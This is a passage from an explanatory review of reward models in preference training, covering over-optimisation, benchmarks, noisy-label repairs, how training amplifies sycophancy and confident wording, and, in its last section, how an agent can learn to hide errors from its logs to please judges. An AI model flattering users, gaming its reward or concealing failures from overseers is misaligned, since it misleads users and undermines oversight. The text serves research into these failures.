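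Pooling is harmless when individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, as with ordinary random error. The fitted scores then rank the answers in the same order as average benefit does. Outside such cases, no method can guarantee the right order from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison records which answer someone preferred but not by how much.

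Ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences is not always a defect. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that maximised average benefit would let a small group with extreme preferences overrule everyone else. But developers should at least know that fitting a reward model to these labels means choosing a voting rule.

The team also found the effect in real data. Anthropic had asked annotators to judge helpfulness in one half of a public dataset and harmlessness in the other. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the combined model.

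Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a spread of scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that spread penalises those on which the labels conflict. In the better of two versions, this cut the figure from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method works here because caution is the right response to a possibly harmful answer. A developer could not use it to decide whose preference should prevail in the Pell Grant case.

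### How training exploits the reward model's errors

A reward model that is right about most answers can still misdirect training, because training concentrates on the answers it scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic account of this problem. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model, had it label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and measured its score from the gold model.

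They optimised in two ways. One was RL. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In both cases the learned score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. They described the gold score R with two formulas, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

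RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the curves, and this β is unrelated to the drift penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more labels gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Like early stopping, the drift penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warned that this last result might depend on their settings.

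Random error alone would not produce such a fall. If the learned score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. If quality and noise had equal variances, half of each gain in score would be real. The fall therefore requires another kind of error, such as one that is largest among the answers that training favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage, because the ranking stays correct. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a harmful case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

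The 2022 experiments used GPT-3 models, but newer ones find the same problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. More divergence helps only until K reaches about log M, after which the policy risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More labels help very slowly. When labels are the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the gain by only about 41%.

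The formula fitted the best gold scores closely, and the pattern held when random errors reversed 33.6% of the labels. A plain log M fitted almost as well in several settings, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had written instead of training a policy, and they leave human preferences for later work.

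*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the rise and fall of the gold score during actual RL. The training score came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, rather than from a preference model. In medical training, the gold score on a separate set of health questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240. It had declined by step 600, while the training score climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

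Developers can stop training near the peak if they have an independent measure of quality. They can also collect fresh labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

### What benchmarks measure

To catch errors that annotators share, benchmark builders increasingly use answers whose correctness they can establish independently. The first widely used benchmark, RewardBench, checks whether the reward model scores the better of two answers higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%.

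The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and ties. One precise instruction is to answer without the letter "u", which a program can check. The ties section has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring red over green. The factual labels are less independent than they look, because two language models judged each answer. The team kept answers on which the models agreed and then spot-checked examples, so a mistake common to both models could survive.

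The best reward model in Malik and colleagues' results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions. In a later comparison, *CLM-as-a-Judge* (October 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 87.6%, but the two tests used different procedures, so the difference does not establish progress. The same model scored 76.4% on JudgeBench, where guessing gives 50%.

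Progress is clearer on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects an inserted error and resists a more polished style (*RightDiff*, 2026). In the scores collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters got 42.1% on the hard setting, which is worse than chance. A newer one with 8 billion parameters, trained on 40 million preference pairs, got 93.5% on the hard setting and 96.0% over all settings. Reward models can evidently learn to value substance over style, at least on the kinds of error that the benchmark inserts.

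*Multimodal RewardBench 2* extends the test to text mixed with images, and judging images remained harder for the models. The best judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right 66% to 75% of the time, compared with more than 90% for people. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

#### Whether a high score predicts a good chatbot

A reward model's benchmark score predicts results well when developers use the model only to choose among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

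The results were different in RL, where the team trained the same starting policy with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores predicted poor results to some extent, but reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers barely improved the policy, because they were built on a different base model than the policy or because their training prompts differed from those used in RL. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the leader.

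Other studies also find that more accurate reward models don't always produce better policies. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. In *R-Align* (2026), the reward models chose the preferred answer between 73% and 76% of the time on the HelpSteer3 dataset, but this accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies (0.366). A stricter measure, which also checked whether the reward model's written reasons were sound, correlated at 0.947. A reward model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, and that reason may lead it to pick wrong answers once the policy starts producing different ones.

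The size of the score gaps matters too, because RL uses the scores themselves, while a benchmark checks only which answer scores higher. If a reward model ranks a policy's answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, the policy has little to learn from. *RRC* (2026) compared a conventional reward model with one that writes out its judgement in words, both trained on the same labels. The second ranked answers much better, but most of its advantage disappeared when its scores were used for RL.

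### Repairs that estimate which labels to trust

Some researchers try to identify and repair wrong labels during training. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every pair has one true preference and that each annotator reports it correctly with a fixed probability η, the annotator's reliability. Both the true preferences and the reliabilities are unknown at the start, so the method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating one and estimating the other.

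In one step, the method estimates the chance w that a label is correct:

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Here p is the chance, according to the policy being trained, that the labelled winner is the better answer. For an annotator with reliability η = 0.9, a label gets a weight w of 0.99 if p is 0.9, but only 0.5 if p is 0.1. In the other step, training moves p towards w, and each annotator's reliability moves towards the average weight of their labels. A label with a low p therefore still raises p, but in this example only from 0.1 towards 0.5, whereas ordinary DPO would push it towards 1.

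Cao and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with reference answers. Adding it to DPO raised the length-corrected win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 28.5% to 35.5%, the largest gain on that measure. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 40.8% to 44.1%. The preference datasets in these tests did not identify annotators, so the method treated all the labels as one person's. On MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators, the method added 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama.

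The gains depend on tuning. Starting η at 0.9 produced the 7-point improvement, but the other starting values the team tried gave 30.9% to 31.4%, an improvement of less than 3 points. A simpler technique, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, did better than the new method in two of the eight combinations of model and training objective. A language model judged the answers, so a higher win rate does not show that they became more accurate.

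In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues propose a related method, RGPO, which also estimates annotators' reliability and infers a true label for each pair. It then gives more weight to pairs on which annotators agree. They report that RGPO outperforms widely used RLHF methods on alignment benchmarks. Weighting pairs by agreement makes sense if disagreement signals carelessness, but if annotators disagree because their tastes or values differ, the policy learns least from the contested questions.

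Neither method can correct an error that most annotators share, because both treat agreement as evidence that a label is correct. Suppose that in every comparison, the same 60% of annotators prefer a well-written answer with a false date, while the other 40% check the date and choose the correct answer. Suppose also that every annotator starts with an estimated reliability of 0.9 and that the policy fits the weighted labels fully in each round. After three rounds of expectation-maximisation, the estimated reliability has risen to 0.98 for the majority and fallen to 0.66 for the minority. The estimated chance that the false answer is better has risen from 60% to 72%, and further rounds raise it more. RGPO would give more weight to a pair on which everyone missed the false date than to one on which a few people noticed it, because the annotators agreed more on the first pair.

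A more flexible model of errors has the same problem. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the chance of a wrong label vary from pair to pair, depending on features such as the length of the answers. Their method can reverse a label that it estimates is more likely wrong than right. But suppose 70% of labels favour A. This would happen if 90% of people truly preferred A and a quarter of the labels were wrong, or if only 10% preferred A and three-quarters of the labels were wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true preferences if its estimates of the error rates are accurate, but the labels alone cannot show which explanation is right. That requires other evidence, such as a fact check when the question is factual.

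## Why agreeable and confident answers win comparisons, and how training amplifies the bias

Besides making the same mistakes, annotators can share a preference for answers that agree with the user or sound more confident. The most closely studied result is sycophancy, in which a chatbot endorses a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. This preference is usually slight, but training can make its effect much larger.

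### What people reward besides correctness

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such preferences in 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's public dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a regression to predict the annotator's choice from these features. It was correct on 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%).

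With everything else equal, a single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong. These results depend on GPT-4's judgement of which features each answer had.

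The same team tested this conflict with 266 misconceptions. For each, they prepared a correction that explained the user's mistake and a persuasive answer that endorsed it, chosen as the best of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. When they got it wrong, they probably could not tell which of two well-argued answers was true. Flattery is an unlikely explanation, because the crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions.

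#### Confident wording

People also miss more errors in confident prose. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers checked 900 texts, mostly written by language models, for ten kinds of error, and another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Unreasonable refusals lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and departures from the information in the prompt lowered it much less, so a text could contain a false statement and still score well.

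In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, and checked 300 texts for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more.

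Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. This doesn't prove that a confident tone caused the high scores, since better texts may also sound more assured. The error counts are better evidence because both groups judged the same texts, although Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own counts were not strictly unbiased.

#### Length

Longer explanations have a similar effect on trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The answers varied in stated certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and came with a long explanation, a short one or none.

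People's confidence in an answer followed the certainty stated in its explanation, but it also rose with the explanation's length. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, which means the data were 25 times more likely if length made a difference than if it made none. The extra text did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would have put more trust in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78% on this measure. The experiment measured trust rather than preference, but an annotator who believes an answer is right has a good reason to prefer it.

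#### Users who want to be right

A user asking about their own conduct has more at stake in the answer than a crowdworker does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments on personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or didn't. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

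In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across 11 existing chatbots, Cheng and colleagues found that answers affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

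The experiments show how users would rate each kind of answer with a thumbs-up button, but not how often a sycophantic answer would win a side-by-side comparison, because each participant saw only one kind. Developers who train on such user feedback risk rewarding sycophancy, a risk illustrated in April 2025, when OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

#### How strong the taste for agreement is

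Agreement is often the right response, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's dataset, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries compare four answers at a time. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it.

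The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

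Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that chatbots learn flattery from annotators who generally prefer it. Annotators' preference for agreeable answers is modest and often largest where agreement is appropriate. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when the user's moral claim was invalid.

The margins are small partly because the two answers were equally agreeable in 40% to 70% of comparisons. In the rest, annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These percentages include cases where the user's claim was valid and do not adjust for other differences between the answers, so they are not estimates of bias. But a 59% majority is large enough to affect a policy trained on these preferences. Bhattacharjee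 and colleagues also note that even if annotators favor agreement because the users' claims are valid, a reward model trained on their choices could learn that agreement is good in general.

### Whether reward models inherit these tastes

A reward model can learn to value confident wording separately from the answer it accompanies. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, using pairs of answers from the first RewardBench. They made two copies of the same answer and added a line stating confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether it came from the better or the worse answer in the pair. When the team put the high number on the worse answer and the low number on the better one, the reward models picked the worse answer much more often.

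Chatbots trained with RLHF show the same pattern. Models stated a wide range of confidence levels on a test of common-sense questions before RLHF, but mostly high ones after it. This is consistent with policies learning overconfidence from reward models, although a before-and-after comparison of existing models can't isolate the cause.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first gives the reward model extra training so that stating high confidence raises the score of a chosen answer and lowers the score of a rejected one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the score during RL:

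adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − running average of scores) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. An answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8 points if it scores 1 point above the running average and loses 0.8 if it scores 1 point below.

Both remedies brought stated confidence closer to actual accuracy. On a set of school math problems, the first cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But neither remedy checks whether an answer is true, so a false answer that annotators like, or that the reward model overrates, still earns a higher reward when it sounds confident.

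#### Newer reward models

Better reward models have reduced some of these biases without removing them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led Malik and colleagues' benchmark. It compared plainly stated answers with the same answers prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five models favoured a plainly stated wrong answer over the same wrong answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

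One test for sycophancy used only questions that a reward model got right when the user suggested nothing, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The reward models then favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The benchmark leader did so 31% of the time, and an older model had the highest rate, 63%.

Part of this may be instability rather than a bias towards agreement. The older model had picked the right answer to all these questions without a suggestion, but with a correct suggestion it favoured the right answer only 60% of the time. But instability can't explain the result for a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which followed correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58% of the time.

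Correcting a bias towards long answers can go too far. The older reward model favoured long answers, as many people do. Developers of several newer models tried to remove that preference, but their models penalised long answers so much that they sometimes ranked a shorter wrong answer above a longer correct one.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases from inside the reward models. Before scoring an answer, a reward model turns it into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. The researchers averaged the representations of hedged answers and of plain ones, and used the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted the part of each new answer's representation that lay along that direction, so that hedging had less influence on the score.

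This reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models. It also reduced the length bias, while general accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. It did not work for sycophancy. Reward models use agreement with the user as evidence of quality, and this evidence is sound when the user is right. Removing the direction for agreement made the models less likely to agree with correct suggestions too, or caused other problems.

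### How training turns a small lean into a large one

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the conditions under which preference training makes a policy more sycophantic. Labels that favour agreement give agreeable answers higher scores, and training then makes those answers more likely.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model endorses it 20% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of annotators prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one. The Bradley-Terry model represents that split as a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. For simplicity, suppose every endorsing answer scores 0.405 and every correcting answer scores 0.

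RL then reweights the starting model's answers by their scores. Shapira and colleagues write each answer's weight as e^(β × r), where r is its score and β is the optimisation pressure. β is 1 divided by the drift penalty in the RLHF objective, so a drift penalty of 0.1 gives β = 10.

At β = 2, each endorsing answer has a weight of e^(2 × 0.405), or 2.25, while each correcting answer has a weight of 1. Out of 100 answers from the starting model, the 20 endorsements now count as 45 and the 80 corrections still count as 80. The new policy therefore endorses the false belief 45 times in 125, or 36% of the time. Greater pressure takes it further:

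| Optimisation pressure (β) | How often the policy endorses the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | about 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Every row uses the same labels. At β = 5, the policy already endorses the belief more often than annotators preferred endorsement. Even a 56% to 44% preference for endorsement, about as large as the biggest single-feature effects that Sharma and colleagues found, would raise the endorsement rate from 20% to 74% at β = 10.

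#### The general rule

The first theorem in the paper covers any trait of an answer, including a confident tone or great length. Let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The change in how often the policy shows the trait is

change = Cov(g, e^(β × r)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers from the starting model and Z is the average weight of those answers. A positive covariance means that answers with the trait tend to have larger weights than the rest, and the trait then becomes more common. In the example at β = 2, the covariance is 0.20 and Z is 1.25, which gives a rise of 0.16, from 20% to 36%.

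The covariance also depends on how often the starting model shows the trait. If the model endorsed the false belief only 1% of the time, the same labels would raise the rate to about 7% at β = 5. If it never endorsed the belief, the optimal policy wouldn't either, because a probability of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. Training therefore has little to amplify if the starting model rarely shifts its answers toward the user's beliefs.

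Best-of-n sampling follows a similar rule, but it weights answers by rank rather than score, so a tiny gap in score can have as much effect as a large one. In the simplified example, every endorsement outranks every correction, so best-of-n selects an endorsement whenever the sample contains one. That happens 59% of the time with four answers and 97% with 16. The effect is weaker in practice because the real scores of endorsements and corrections overlap.

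#### From labels to the gap

Whether a score gap arises between endorsing and correcting answers depends on how annotators compare the two. If the Bradley-Terry model can fit annotators' preferences exactly and the developer has unlimited labels, the average score gap equals the average log-odds that an endorsement beats a correction. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing.

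Even when the model fits imperfectly, the theory guarantees a gap in favour of endorsement as long as the error is small. Suppose all the win probabilities, both true and predicted, lie between 20% and 80%. An average log-odds of 0.405 then guarantees the gap if the model's predictions are off by less than about 6.5 percentage points on average.

Endorsing answers can win most comparisons without producing such a gap. Suppose 90% of them win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are crude flattery and win only 1%. Endorsements still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because losing 99% of comparisons implies a very low score. Very weak training would then make the policy slightly less sycophantic, but stronger training would make it more sycophantic, because it drops the crude answers and keeps the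 persuasive ones. At β = 2, the endorsement rate would be 34%.

A few very high-scoring corrections can cause training to reduce the endorsement rate, even when endorsements score higher on average. Suppose all endorsements score 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and 5% score 5. At β = 0.5, the endorsement rate rises slightly, from 20% to 21%. With stronger training, at β = 1, it falls to 7.5% because the corrections that score 5 now have most of the probability. The gap in average scores predicts the effect of weak training, but the effect of strong training depends on the highest-scoring answers of each kind.

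#### Why annotators would prefer endorsement

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why annotators may prefer agreeable answers. An annotator may like an answer because it seems supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may share the user's misconception and prefer the answer that matches it. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having different people write the prompts and label the answers would produce less sycophantic chatbots, but they did not test this.

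The comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed give mixed support to the idea that people favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt. Chatbot Arena voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, showed by far the largest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. Over all claims, however, the preference for agreement was slightly larger among Anthropic's crowdworkers, who judged answers as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in their users, topics and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt.

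### Testing the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues first measured how often reward models favour agreement. They used prompts in which a user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the chatbot's previous answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's position and 64 with instructions to be accurate and to correct the user. Three open reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all 128 answers.

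The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, so optimisation should make a policy less sycophantic on those prompts.

These percentages are rough. The two instructions may have produced answers that differed in tone or length as well as in agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have responded to style. At least one prompt has no right answer, because the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models were also small compared with those companies use.

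The team then tested the prediction about direction. They divided the prompts by whether the average score favoured agreement or correction, then applied best-of-n sampling to answers from a different model. As n increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the first group of prompts and less sycophantic on the second, as the theory predicts. The test is less demanding than it may appear, because the team used the same reward model to divide the prompts and to select the answers. It mainly shows that a gap measured on answers written specifically to agree or correct also predicts what happens with answers a model produces normally.

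The researchers also compared two existing open models, one before and one after RL on preferences, and found the second more sycophantic. This is consistent with the theory, but a single pair of models is weak evidence of how common the effect is.

#### Mixed results in real training

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that optimising against the reward model for Claude 2 could increase or reduce sycophancy. Anthropic had trained that reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. As RL progressed, the policy gave more flattering feedback on texts that the user liked, and more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made an earlier Claude model less likely to repeat such mistakes or change its answer to match a user's suggestion.

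A reward model that usually favours truthful answers can still fail to remove much of the sycophancy. In tests on misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favoured the sycophantic answer 45% of the time.

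The team then sampled 4,096 answers per misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and picked the highest-scoring one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge of truth made the selection. Sycophancy was also present before RL began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it.

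In a later experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how the effect grew during training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from an AI judge, whose grading instructions emphasised either one of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, or its opposite. Emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than emphasising its opposite, and the difference grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

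The steady growth is what the theory predicts when a judge's scores favour agreement. But the final difference was modest, even though the researchers had looked for values that would lead the judge to favour sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

### A penalty for agreement

If a score gap drives the change, subtracting the gap should stop it. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering an answer's score by an amount λ whenever it endorses a false belief:

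corrected score = r − λ × A

Here A is 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to prompts that contain a false belief. They prove that the right size for a given prompt is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

where m₁ is the average weight e^(β × r) of the endorsing answers and m₀ is that of the correcting answers. In the worked example, λ is 0.405 at any β, which cancels the gap exactly and returns the endorsement rate to 20%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the resulting one is the closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced. This is the sense in which the correction is minimal, and it is meant to preserve the other benefits of preference training. It doesn't make the policy any less sycophantic than the starting model was.

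Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much compute, so the researchers also describe a single penalty for all prompts containing false beliefs. This penalty keeps sycophancy from rising on average, but it can still rise on some prompts.

Either version needs a reliable way to detect endorsement during training. A language model could judge each answer, or a small classifier could read the policy's internal activations. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a chatbot can endorse one through what it leaves out, so any detector will make mistakes. Training will then favour answers that endorse the belief in ways the detector misses, just as it exploits errors in a reward model. The formula also works only if someone knows which beliefs are false. A penalty applied to every belief would penalise the chatbot for agreeing with users who are right, which is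 the problem Fein and colleagues ran into.

Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their correction. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the score. It remains unknown whether the minimal penalty reduces sycophancy in RL, and whether it preserves more of the policy's other abilities than a cruder penalty would.

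### Whether comparisons themselves are at fault

Quan Cheng (2026), who did not work on the experiments on personal conflicts, argues in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that corrections of this kind leave the underlying flaw in place, which is asking people which answer is better. "Better" combines qualities such as accuracy, tone and level of detail, and the right balance among them depends on the person and the situation. A single choice between two answers loses most of this information. Agreement with the user is a simple feature that tends to accompany good answers, so the reward model learns it in place of what people value. On this view, more preference data cannot solve the problem.

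Cheng proposes asking what is wrong with an answer instead. Someone can check for a factual error, a contradiction or a breach of a safety rule without weighing every other quality, and each new prohibition rules out more bad answers. Cheng expects that, with enough prohibitions, the remaining answers will be roughly acceptable. The paper contains no new experiments, but it cites work in which models learned mathematics about as well from penalties for wrong solutions as from standard RL. Cheng concedes that this approach may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would keep preference training for them.

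Cheng is right that more labels of the same kind will not remove a bias that most annotators share. But the comparison format alone does not produce this bias. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, training on comparisons pushes the policy towards correcting users whenever annotators prefer correction strongly enough. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers usually preferred correction to agreement when it came with an explanation, and the reward models in Shapira and colleagues' tests favoured correction on most prompts.

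Asking annotators what is wrong with an answer doesn't avoid the bias. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether texts contained factual errors, and they still missed more errors in assertive texts. Annotators can only report errors they recognise, whichever question the developer asks. Prohibitions may work well for mathematics because a program can check the answer.

Sharma and colleagues' results do not support the claim that Claude, which Anthropic trained partly on written principles, is less sycophantic than chatbots trained mainly on human preferences, though the paper also cites them as evidence for it. When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, and GPT-4 was the model that best withstood wrong suggestions. Written principles can even favor sycophancy. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a language model turned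 "social harmony" into instructions for the judge to reward answers that avoid correcting users who are factually wrong.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend keeping comparisons but changing which ones go into training. Developers would recruit more representative annotators, check how often annotators prefer agreement when the user is wrong, and rebalance the data where they do so too often. The team has not trained a model on data rebalanced this way. On the team's own test of 14 existing chatbots, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% when the prompt contained no personal information about the user. Adding a profile of the user raised the rate for every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, without any further training.

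## Whether preference training teaches models to mislead the people who judge them

Preference training favours whatever raises an answer's score, and people can only judge what they see. If a model can make a poor answer look good more easily than it can produce a good one, training will push it towards making poor answers look good, much as Shapira and colleagues' amplification theorem predicts for flattery. Someone who checks the facts can still catch a flattering answer that is false, but hidden failures and invented evidence are harder to catch because they make the checking less accurate.

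When answers that leave judges with false beliefs score well, training reinforces them, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

### What a judge cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what happens when a judge sees only part of what an AI agent did. In their setup, the agent takes a series of actions and the judge sees a record of them, such as a log file. Different sequences of events may produce the same record. The judge scores a record by averaging the values of the sequences that could have produced it, weighted by how likely each one seems, and then chooses between records according to the Bradley-Terry model. A reward model fitted to unlimited labels of this kind learns how good a sequence of events looks to the judge, which may differ from how good it is.

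One of their examples is an agent that has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package that lets programs use the graphics card. The agent scores 1 point if it installs only the driver, 11 if it also installs CUDA, and −4 if it tries to install CUDA and fails. It can also add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. A hidden failure scores −5, because the judge would rather know about it.

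Suppose half of all attempts succeed. A log that mentions the driver but not CUDA could mean that the agent stopped after the driver (worth 1) or that it failed and hid the error (worth −5). A judge who finds these equally likely values the log at −2. That is better than the −4 for a failure the agent reports openly, so hiding errors pays:

| What the agent does | True average value | How it looks to the judge |
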